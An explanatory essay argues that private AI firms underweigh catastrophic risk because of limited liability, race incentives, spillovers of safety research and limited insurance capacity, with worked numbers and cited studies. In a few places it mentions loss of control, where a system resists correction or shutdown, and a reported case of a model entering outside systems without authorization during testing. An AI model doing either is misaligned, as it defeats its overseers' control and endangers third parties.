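# Externalities and race incentives: the case against leaving catastrophic AI risk to private firms

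## The argument in outline and the firms it concerns

The case against leaving catastrophic AI risk to private firms is an economic argument about who should decide how much danger to accept from the most capable AI systems. The argument is that a firm bears only a fraction of the harm it might cause, and that any firm that slows down for safety loses ground to its competitors. Neither problem requires the people in charge to be greedy or careless. Economists make similar arguments about pollution and overfishing, where decent people running ordinary businesses can together do great damage.

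Stewardship, in this debate, means holding a dangerous capability and deciding, on behalf of everyone exposed to it, how fast and how safely to develop it. AI companies already do this. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes a case from 2025. Several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, but released them anyway with extra safeguards. The companies ran the tests, judged the results and chose the safeguards, and the people whom such weapons would have harmed had no part in those decisions.

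Three harms dominate the discussion. The first is biological weapons, where AI could give a small group the expertise to make and spread a pathogen it could not have made alone. The second is large cyberattacks, in which attackers use AI to break into power grids, banks or hospitals faster than defenders can repair them. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. Smaller incidents of these kinds have already happened. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that Anthropic has disclosed incidents in which its model got into real outside systems without authorization during security testing.

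Nobody knows how likely a full-scale AI catastrophe is. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites a 2023 survey of over 2,500 AI experts whose median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5 percent. The paper also cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 10 to 25 percent chance of an AI catastrophe. These are informed guesses, but the argument holds at much lower probabilities, since even a chance well under 1 percent would be worth a great deal of money to avoid.

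### The firms

A frontier firm is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. Five American companies come up repeatedly.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. It had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). At the first day's closing price, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Its revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026) and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

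OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is also a public benefit corporation, controlled by a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation. According to the company's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time, though it held only 26 percent of the shares after the October 2025 reorganization. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent. Investors in a November 2026 funding round reportedly valued the business at $1.25 trillion, on annualized revenue of about $50 billion (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027.

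xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is no longer a separate firm. It merged with the rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and SpaceX went public in June. Its market value soon passed $2 trillion and overtook Meta's, according to Lee (2026), in *SpaceX's US$2T debut forces Wall Street to tear up mega-cap map*. Meta itself and Google, which belongs to the listed company Alphabet, are conventional corporations that can pay for AI research out of advertising.

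The five firms are rivals, but some have financial ties to one another. Google has invested in Anthropic, and nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run.

### Externality, tail risk and race

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. A driver who joins a crowded motorway at rush hour means no harm, but thinks about their own delay, not the few seconds they add to the journey of everyone behind. Externalities can also be benefits, as when a firm invents a good method for keeping AI models under control but cannot easily charge others for it. Friedman points out that rivals can copy such tools once they are public, so firms have too little reason to pay for inventing them.

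A tail risk is a small probability of a very large loss. Faulty wiring in an old house is a familiar example. An owner who never has the wiring checked spends less each year than a neighbor who does, until there is a fire. A long run without accidents is therefore poor evidence that a tail risk is under control, and judging managers by their annual results tends to reward those who skip precautions.

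A race is a contest in which a firm gets a larger share of a prize by arriving before its rivals, so each firm gains from speed even when all would prefer to go slower. For example, two reporters with the same story would both like another day to check the facts, but whoever publishes second gets very little, so both publish tonight.

### The premises

Critics put the pieces together in different orders. Laid out in full, the case has five premises.

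1. A catastrophe would cost other people far more than it would cost the firm that caused it. For scale, Friedman uses an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. That is about nine times what Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading. Friedman's other benchmark, the $125 billion of damage from Hurricane Katrina, gives a different picture: Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The premise is therefore about the far tail. A firm this size could, on paper, pay for a hurricane.

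2. Neither insurance nor the courts make up the difference. A court cannot collect more than a firm owns, which is what lawyers mean by calling a defendant judgment-proof. As for insurance, Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document it published for prospective shareholders on 26 October 2026, that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe, as Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, reported. Lawyers write the risk sections of such documents to list every conceivable misfortune, and this one runs to about 94 pages, so the warning says little about how likely a catastrophe is. It does show that the company could not promise its investors full cover.

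3. Competition rewards speed. The firm that first brings a much better model to market can expect more customers and easier access to capital, and money or computing power moved to safety work is lost to that contest. The people running the firms largely agree. Amodei has written of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", a line that Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, quotes with approval. Musk, in remarks Friedman reproduces, described years of dragging his feet on AI, then deciding that it would happen with or without him and that he would rather take part. Debts of a kind push the same way: OpenAI reportedly had more than $665 billion of commitments for chips and data centers by July 2026, and it needs revenue to meet them.

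4. Promises that firms make voluntarily therefore weaken. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, Bengio and colleagues found, and most risk management remained voluntary. A firm that can amend its own promise will feel the strongest pull to do so when keeping it becomes expensive, and that is also when the promise would do some good.

5. Firms that hold out lose ground. A developer that ships later earns less and raises less, so it trains weaker models, and its caution ends up governing a shrinking part of the industry.

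Some of the premises could hold even if others failed. The first two would apply even to a monopolist, which would still weigh only its own losses. The third would apply, though less severely, even to firms that paid in full for every accident, because part of what the winner of a race gains is taken from the loser, and each firm will spend and hurry to get it. Anyone who wants to show that firms will take enough care on their own therefore has to answer both arguments. The fourth and fifth premises address the obvious hope that conscientious founders will bind themselves and carry on despite these incentives.

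The fifth premise looks the weakest at first sight, because Anthropic has built its public identity around safety and yet, according to Karpf, a critic, is winning the race. Either caution is less of a competitive disadvantage than the premise assumes, or Anthropic has not held back from the race in the way the premise describes. Karpf takes the second view, noting that Amodei's worries were not strong enough to delay the share sale.

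### Two conclusions

Some people conclude from these premises only that firms will take too little care unless something outside them changes their incentives. Others draw the much stronger conclusion that firms should not be the stewards.

Friedman accepts the first three premises, roughly as stated here, but draws only the weak conclusion, which Friedman uses to argue for keeping the firms in charge of much of the safety work. Friedman proposes making all frontier firms share the cost when one of them causes damage it cannot pay for, and then letting them work out how to reduce the danger, because they know the technology better than regulators and can act faster.

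Karpf argues for something close to the strong conclusion while granting that Amodei is sincere. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and enforces the requirement with heavy fines, and that evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill will end up captured or outmatched. Karpf instead compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

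That is a good argument against trusting firms to supervise themselves, but the strong conclusion also requires some other steward who would do better. A government agency answers to more of the people at risk. But its officials would not personally pay for a catastrophe either, they usually know less about the models, and states race each other too. An international body might avoid some of that rivalry, if governments could agree to create one. Stopping development altogether would also need an enforcer. Karpf suggests, following the former US regulator Lina Khan, that the Federal Trade Commission could do far more to hold the industry liable for harm. This would change the firms' incentives, so it fits the weak conclusion as well as the strong one.

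### The replies

Defenders of private stewardship offer several replies. Some expect insurers to charge reckless firms more. Others would change liability law so that damages cover losses too large for any single firm to pay. Defenders also argue that rivals may hold back together because they share an interest in avoiding disaster, since executives are as vulnerable to a pandemic as anyone else and one company's accident would lead to regulation of them all. Several founders set out to make AI safe and built corporate structures meant to protect that aim. Concern for reputation may also restrain firms, if customers avoid developers they consider dangerous. Employees can also quit, and Anthropic told prospective shareholders that staff who joined for its safety mission might leave if they felt the company was not living up to it.

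### What the law already requires

The argument concerns decisions that the law leaves to firms, and the law has begun to restrict some of them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the news site The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Anthropic took in about $1 million in revenue every eleven minutes in the second quarter of 2026. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in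 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These state laws mainly make firms disclose what they do, and largely leave them to decide how much risk to accept and how fast to go. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the systemic risks they create. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). At OpenAI's current revenue, the maximum fine would be about $1.5 billion.

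## Why a firm counts only part of the harm it risks

Suppose a frontier firm's shares are worth $900 billion and an accident with one of its models would do $5 trillion of damage. The owners can lose at most $900 billion, and the other $4.1 trillion falls on people outside the firm. A firm that looks after only its owners' money will therefore treat the accident as if it would do $900 billion of damage.

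This affects which safety measures the firm will buy. Let A be what the owners have at stake, H the harm (larger than A), and Δp the amount by which a safety measure cuts the probability of the accident. On average the measure saves society Δp·H, but it saves the firm at most Δp·A. If the measure costs c, society gains whenever c is below Δp·H, while the firm gains only when c is below Δp·A. For a measure that cuts the probability by one percentage point, the limits are:

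- for the firm, 0.01 × $900 billion = $9 billion
- for society, 0.01 × $5 trillion = $50 billion

The firm will reject such a measure whether it costs $10 billion or $49 billion, though society would be better off with it at either price.

The gap does little damage if every useful precaution is cheap. Extra testing or another security team costs far less than $9 billion, but a delay can cost that much. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026). A firm with sales like that could lose an amount within the gap by keeping its products off the market for three months. The argument is therefore strongest for the most expensive precautions, and fairly weak for routine work that greatly reduces risk for little money.

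### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) presents the standard version of this idea. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who faces a liability of $100,000 will behave as though the liability were $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it could never pay more than $100 million.

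In Shavell's model, a party that might injure others chooses how much to spend on care, x. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. Society does best by minimizing x + p(x)·H, the cost of care plus the expected harm, where H is the harm an accident would cause. A party that has assets A, less than H, and cares only about its average losses minimizes x + p(x)·A, so it stops spending sooner. With the numbers above, the firm stops when another $1 billion would cut the probability by 0.11 percentage points, although society would do best if it continued until another $1 billion would cut it by only 0.02 points.

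Shavell also showed that parties who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause will take up dangerous activities too readily. If a new model carries a 2 percent chance of the $5 trillion accident, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the firm counts only $18 billion of it and so will release the model if it earns $60 billion. Releasing it could still be the right decision if customers gain much more from the model than they pay for it, since the firm ignores that benefit too. But those gains don't justify skipping a precaution that would leave the model just as useful.

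A firm's incentive to take care also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose a measure costs $15 billion and cuts the probability of an accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. Under strict liability, the measure lowers the firm's expected bill from $18 billion to $9 billion, a saving smaller than its price, so the firm doesn't buy it. Under a negligence rule that requires the measure, buying it lowers the expected bill from $18 billion to nothing, so the firm does. Shavell proved more generally that a negligence rule can induce proper care from a party whose assets are smaller than the harm.

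This depends on a court knowing what proper care is, and Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes safety standards in frontier AI as still in flux. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, also reviews a complication that the economist Randolph Beard found. If an accident bankrupted a firm, it would lose the money it had spent on precautions anyway, so precautions come at a discount. But the discount is only as large as the chance of the accident, so at 2 percent it is two cents on the dollar, far too little to close the gap.

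The owners' losses stop at $900 billion because of limited liability, the legal rule that shareholders can lose what they put into a company but do not owe its debts. The rule is very valuable, since few people would hold shares in hundreds of companies through a pension fund if they could lose their homes to any one company's debts. But it protects wealthy founders in the same way, and usually protects a parent company from its subsidiaries' debts. When a corporate group causes a disaster, the victims' first difficulty may be that the company they can sue is much poorer than the group.

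### Harms that no court award reaches

Human extinction is the extreme case, since it would leave nobody to sue or to collect damages. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem" and notes that governments could not pay for it either. At $1 million a life, far less than rich countries usually spend to save one, eight billion lives come to $8,000 trillion. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would then be worth $8 billion to the people now alive, but only $1.75 million to Anthropic's shareholders, who have $1.75 trillion at stake. Shareholders also want to stay alive, but that motive is separate from their financial interest in the company. Some lawyers would add punitive damages to smaller, related accidents, so that a firm pays something for the risk while courts can still enforce payment.

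A firm may also leave out much of the harm it risks in other countries, because victims there would find it hard to collect damages. The $16 trillion estimate of the coronavirus pandemic's cost covers only the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's people. Because most of the company's property is in America, victims elsewhere would have to sue in an American court, or win at home and then persuade an American court to enforce the judgment. Some would manage it, but a farmer in Bangladesh whose family died from an engineered virus probably would not.

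A firm may also leave out harm that nobody can prove it caused. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that economists long treated two kinds of defendant as one: those who cannot pay and those whom the victims never identify. Even a company whose name people know can escape liability for years, as happened with asbestos. The resulting diseases took a long time to appear, struck only some of the people exposed and sometimes had other possible causes. Hiller describes how these conditions allowed the manufacturer Johns-Manville to postpone liability and sometimes escape it.

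AI could cause many harms that are hard to trace to a particular firm. Investigators of a pandemic might never learn whether the people who made the pathogen used a chatbot, which one they used, or whether they could have managed without it. Trout thinks developers are unlikely to be liable under present law for many harms that arise when AI agents from different sources interact, because it would be hard to establish who caused what.

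If victims could prove their case only one time in four, the firm's expected payment would fall to a quarter of its previous level, and the most it would spend to avoid that payment would fall from $9 billion to $2.25 billion. Difficulty proving a case affects the incentives of rich firms too. A company with $900 billion could pay in full for a $100 billion accident, but at those odds it would count only $25 billion of the damage.

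### Safety knowledge that rivals can use

A firm also counts only part of the benefit when it discovers how to make AI safer. Safety knowledge is close to what economists call a public good, because one developer's use of it leaves just as much for the others and, as Friedman noted, rivals can copy it once it is public.

Suppose a $20 billion research program would cut the chance of a $5 trillion accident by half a percentage point at each of five firms like the one above. The firm that pays for it would reduce its own expected losses by $4.5 billion. The five together would save $22.5 billion, so they should fund it jointly, but none will fund it alone. Society's expected losses would fall by $125 billion. If each firm were liable for the whole harm, a single firm would save $25 billion by funding the program, so it would go ahead. But if the program cost $60 billion, even full liability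 would not lead one firm to fund it alone.

Trout argues that catastrophe research is especially exposed to this problem. It consists mostly of ideas, which spread more easily than machines, and its costs come early and do not depend on how many customers a firm has. More competitors can make the problem worse, because each then has a smaller business over which to spread the same cost. Trout names three young fields with plenty of basic work left to do: controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, testing them for dangerous abilities, and working out what happens inside their neural networks. The founding papers Trout cites for the first two came from the nonprofits Redwood Research and METR, but the one for the third came from OpenAI, so companies do pay for some of this work.

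AI developers have good reason to pay for safety research when customers notice the results. Trout's example is hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to present invented claims as fact. Developers work hard on it because curing it would win business, but preventing an accident that has never happened wins few customers. Trout also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. That is only weak evidence of underinvestment, since researchers in most fields would like more research.

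### Evidence from hazardous industries

Governments have often dealt with polluters that could not pay. Under the American Superfund law of 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency can make companies pay to clean up toxic sites. It claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from the mining company Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered a fraction of what it had claimed.

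Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, tested whether companies pollute more when they expect to avoid paying for the damage. They studied the effects of a 1998 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*. Before the decision, some federal appeals courts made parent companies pay for an insolvent subsidiary's pollution if they controlled the subsidiary, or could have. The Supreme Court ruled that control was not enough and that the parent must have operated the polluting facility itself. Akey and Appel compared plants in regions where the ruling gave parents new protection with plants in regions where courts already applied a narrow rule. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies, and they compared each plant with others that had the same parent and others that used the same chemicals.

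Over the next five years, ground pollution at the newly protected plants rose by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. The plants also made 15 to 17 percent fewer production process changes that reduce pollution. Output and employment barely changed, so the extra pollution came from less care. Most of the increase came from subsidiaries in weak financial health, as Shavell's theory predicts, because a parent's protection matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay.

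This is good evidence that the effect is real, but much weaker evidence of how large it would be for AI. Chemical plants pollute every year and report what they release, and the ruling changed only the parent companies' liability, leaving the subsidiaries liable as before.

Companies can also move dangerous work to firms with little to lose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards such as occupational disease, where the damages are large and the illness appears long after exposure. A small firm may have closed by the time anyone sues. They examined the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, and linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky industries. They suspect that larger companies were shedding their most hazardous tasks.

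Later work supports only part of that account. Alberini and Austin's *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2002) found that state laws imposing strict liability on polluters made accidental releases rarer and less severe, even though some of the firms involved could not have paid for a large accident. Smaller firms were associated with more releases in the states with strict liability, which suggests that they had taken on riskier work, but the paper did not find that the number of small firms had necessarily grown. An AI developer could similarly try to evade liability by leaving its riskiest applications to a start-up with few assets, though a start-up could not easily afford to train a frontier model.

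### Whether frontier firms are too rich for this to matter

In a 2025 article, Trout examines which AI companies are really judgment-proof and concludes that being unable to pay full damages is not the main problem with their incentives. Trout had previously argued the opposite and calls the conclusion a surprise.

The benchmark was a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay that, since each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Trout thought such a bill might also bankrupt Anthropic, though it was the start-up most likely to raise the money from investors. OpenAI was harder to judge, because it had little spare cash but many willing backers. Trout considered xAI less likely to go bankrupt than its revenue implied, partly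 because Elon Musk was worth $374 billion. Musk's wealth is a doubtful reason, because limited liability means he could let the company fail.

These figures are now badly out of date.

| Company | Trout's figures, 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Valued at about $60 billion, with revenue of about $2 billion a year | Worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, with revenue of $16.8 billion in one quarter |
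| OpenAI | Valued at $300 billion, with revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 | Reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion, with revenue of about $50 billion a year |
| xAI | Valued at $80 billion, with revenue of about $100 million a year | Part of SpaceX, whose market value passed $2 trillion |

Anthropic's cash alone, even before its share sale, could have paid the $20 billion bill six times over. In 2025 its owners had $600 million at stake for each percentage point of catastrophe risk, and they now have about $17.5 billion at stake for each point. By Shavell's logic this growth should have made the company more careful. But Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If a catastrophe bankrupted the company, its suppliers could claim the same money as the victims.

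Trout is right that these companies can pay for a $20 billion accident, but chose that figure because insurers could cover it and deliberately did not estimate how large the damages might be. The case against leaving catastrophic AI risk to private firms concerns losses in the trillions, and at that scale even a company worth $1.75 trillion counts only part of the harm.

Trout's other argument is harder to dismiss. It rests on the intuition that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. That seems likely to be correct. If so, these companies may not be responding fully even to the losses they would bear themselves, and making them richer or more heavily insured would not be enough to fix this. Trout puts more weight on the contest for market share, spillovers from safety research, and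 the fear of going out of business.

### The fear of going out of business

In Shavell's model, an accident can cost a company only the assets it has today. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric pointed out in 2017 that the owners of a bankrupt company also lose its future profits. Trout explains how this gives them a survival motive, which can lead the company to take too much care or too little, depending on what is most likely to put it out of business.

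If the main threat is an accident, owners may take more care than is efficient. A company might have little cash but a future worth $900 billion to its owners, and risk an accident that would cost other people $50 billion. If investors panicked after the accident and refused to lend, the company would fail and the owners would lose everything. They would therefore pay up to $9 billion to cut the probability of an accident by one percentage point, though that reduction is worth only $500 million to the victims.

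If the main threat to a firm is commercial failure, safety spending can itself endanger the firm. In the example of the $5 trillion accident, a measure that costs $5 billion and cuts the probability by one point is well within the firm's limit of $9 billion. But if the time and money involved also raised the chance of commercial failure by half a point, the owners would lose another $4.5 billion on average. The total of $9.5 billion would exceed the limit, so the firm would turn the measure down. It would then take even less care than the judgment-proof problem predicts.

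Trout thinks AI start-ups are in this position because they spend heavily and depend on investors who expect rapid growth. That was a fair description of Anthropic in early 2025, but it is less obviously true now, since the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Still, Mowshowitz interprets its prospectus to mean that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, and it must pay its computing bills whether or not it keeps growing. Evans and Gilpatric's model may also fit the industry badly. They assumed that a company's profits cluster around a middling outcome, but acknowledged that a firm betting on a major new product may face outcomes closer to great success or ruin. In that case, the care a company takes can rise and fall irregularly as it gets richer.

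Airlines provide some evidence that financial pressure affects safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, allowing for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience and other conditions. Airlines with lower margins had more accidents the following year, especially small and midsize airlines. Rose could not observe spending on safety directly, so the link might have some other cause.

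However, a later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than they had recently been. According to Brigham Young University, which announced the results, an airline's chance of an accident was 7 percent lower for every 10 percent by which its profits missed or beat its target. One possible explanation is that managers are most tempted to cut safety spending when a small saving would let them hit the target. If so, a thriving company with a demanding forecast to meet may be riskier than one in serious trouble.

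These calculations assume that managers know the odds. Trout reviews research showing that people often treat a very small probability as zero, and that start-up founders tend to be unusually confident. Managers also hold their posts for only a few years, so most will have moved on before a rare accident happens. Competition may also favor poor judges of risk, because the developer most willing to build a dangerous system quickly is often the one that most underestimates the danger. If managers believe that a precaution cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points when it actually cuts it by 1 point, they will pay at most $900 million for it instead of $9 billion.

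## Why insurance does not supply the missing price

An insurer can correct managers who underestimate a risk, because it makes its own estimate and charges for it. Suppose the firm from the earlier examples, whose shares are worth $900 billion, has a 2 percent chance each year of causing the $5 trillion accident. It buys a policy that pays victims the first $20 billion. The insurer would pay out an average of $400 million a year, so it must charge at least that much. The firm has to pay the premium now, even if its managers think the accident will never happen. If a safety measure halves the risk, the fair premium falls by $200 million.

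Insurers can also inspect their customers, insist on precautions or refuse cover. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives several examples. Fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build in brick, and American car insurers paid for crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. In the 1910s, the law made employers responsible for workplace injuries. Insurers then sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery explains some of that fall, but the insurers probably helped.

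In that last case, the law had to act before the insurers did. The *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), written by experts advising California, suggested that insurance alone would make AI companies bear their costs. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI objected that insurance probably won't work without liability. A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, so if victims could prove their case only one time in four, the fair premium would be a quarter of the expected harm. A firm also has little reason to buy cover for damages beyond its own assets, because without insurance the victims would bear those losses.

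The size of the policy matters even more. With a perfectly priced $20 billion policy, the firm would pay at most $9.2 billion to cut the probability of the accident by one percentage point, up from $9 billion without the policy. The same cut is worth $50 billion to society. To close the gap, the policy would have to cover the other $4.1 trillion. The fair premium would then be $82 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace.

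### Whether catastrophic AI risk is insurable

Insurers prefer many similar customers whose losses are independent. They want losses to be accidental, with a clear cause and amount, and they want enough data to calculate the odds. They also need to be able to survive the largest possible loss, and they need customers who will not become careless once insured. House fires meet these conditions fairly well.

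Catastrophic AI risk clearly fails the test of independence, because there are only a few frontier firms and a great many businesses rely on their models. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, compare this with how companies everywhere depend on Windows and Amazon's cloud service. A flaw in one widely used model could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's customers at once, and selling more policies would only increase the total payout.

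The lack of data is a less decisive objection. Nobody has records of past AI catastrophes, but Trout points out that every new risk starts without a loss history. Trout also notes that testers can attack a live AI system cheaply, unlike a nuclear reactor. Such tests show how often a safeguard fails, but they reveal much less about how many people with access to a laboratory would exploit the failure or how many people would die.

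Trout found that insurers handle rare disasters reasonably well when they know they are exposed, but badly otherwise. Life insurers had modeled pandemics for years and came through the coronavirus fairly well. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns, and some thought they had excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise. AI catastrophes have had so much publicity that insurers could hardly overlook them, but many of the ways one might happen are still unknown.

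Moral hazard, the tendency of insured customers to take less care, is probably a smaller problem here than in most insurance. The firm in the example would still lose its whole $900 billion, so a $20 billion policy would hardly make it careless. The studies of pollution insurance that Trout reviews suggest the same. Cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies less careful, but cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced the harm. Deliberate misuse is harder to insure, because criminals adapt to whatever precautions an insurer demands.

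### How much cover insurers will sell

The largest property and liability policies appear to be in the low billions of dollars, for customers such as airlines and nuclear operators. Some companies hold several policies, but Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total. The $5 trillion accident would cost 250 times that limit, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about 800 times that limit. All American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of around $1.1 trillion, which must also back their policies on houses, cars and factories.

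Insurers may also withdraw after a loss they could afford. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, a record at the time. Many then stopped covering terrorism or raised their prices steeply, and O'Hare Airport in Chicago paid more than 275 times as much as before for each dollar of cover.

Ordinary business policies already leave out much of what an AI catastrophe might involve. Trout thinks they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. An AI-assisted attack that shut down a power grid would probably fall under at least one of these exclusions.

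Many older policies neither include nor exclude damage from smaller AI accidents, and courts tend to read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favor. Insurers have been adding explicit exclusions. In 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared new ones for generative AI. By April 2026 state insurance commissioners had reportedly approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

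A few specialty insurers and start-ups, including Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, are competing to provide dedicated AI cover instead. This cover can reassure businesses that worry about buying an unreliable AI product. But Trout concedes that insurers do not want to knowingly cover AI catastrophes, and that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot buy enough cover even for the lawsuits they already face.

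The insurers' retreat might itself improve safety. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* notes that after insurers grew nervous about cyberattacks in the 2010s, multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, became standard. Refusing cover puts pressure on companies that cannot do business without it. Many companies that use AI are in that position, but frontier firms have kept operating without adequate insurance. Their customers may press them to fix everyday faults but have much less reason to ask about the risk of a pandemic.

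Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. The company also warned that the insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Even unlimited money would not make up for a lack of expertise, because an insurer that cannot tell a careful developer from a reckless one has no basis for charging them different prices.

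Anthropic also disclosed that insurance had not fully paid for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that it had given indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses, without an upper limit (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The settlement was less than a tenth of the most that Trout thinks a company could insure. The indemnities expose Anthropic to the kind of open-ended risk that insurers avoid.

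### Whether insurers would make AI safer

American officials once hoped that insurers would improve computer security. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security convened experts to find ways to expand the cyber insurance market. It expected insurers to learn from claims which defenses worked and to offer discounts to companies that adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the market grew but insurers did not do this. Companies hid many attacks, and the attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

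Most insurers also relied on questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication and still have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Because insurers could not measure security well, they generally set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security usually paid the same. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to have the same problems, since AI systems are even harder to assess and insurers competing for customers will avoid expensive inspections.

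Trout replies that even crude premiums would discourage firms from taking on too much risky activity, because premiums rise with the size of the business. But this effect would be tiny at the $2 billion or more of catastrophe cover that Trout has proposed requiring frontier firms to carry. Even at 10 percent of the limit, a very high rate, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, and Anthropic took in that much in a little over a day in the third quarter of 2026. A premium based on revenue would also not reflect any danger from a model that escapes its developer's control before it has earned anything.

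Trout's better argument is that insurers can set a minimum standard without pricing each firm accurately. Cyber insurers now scan many customers' systems continuously and agree on certain defenses to require. An AI insurer could similarly refuse to cover any developer that skipped certain tests. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would know what to require, because experts agree on little beyond broad ideas such as audits, testing and transparency. Trout is probably right that a minimum standard could catch an unusually reckless firm, but it would do little to raise standards at firms that already run such tests.

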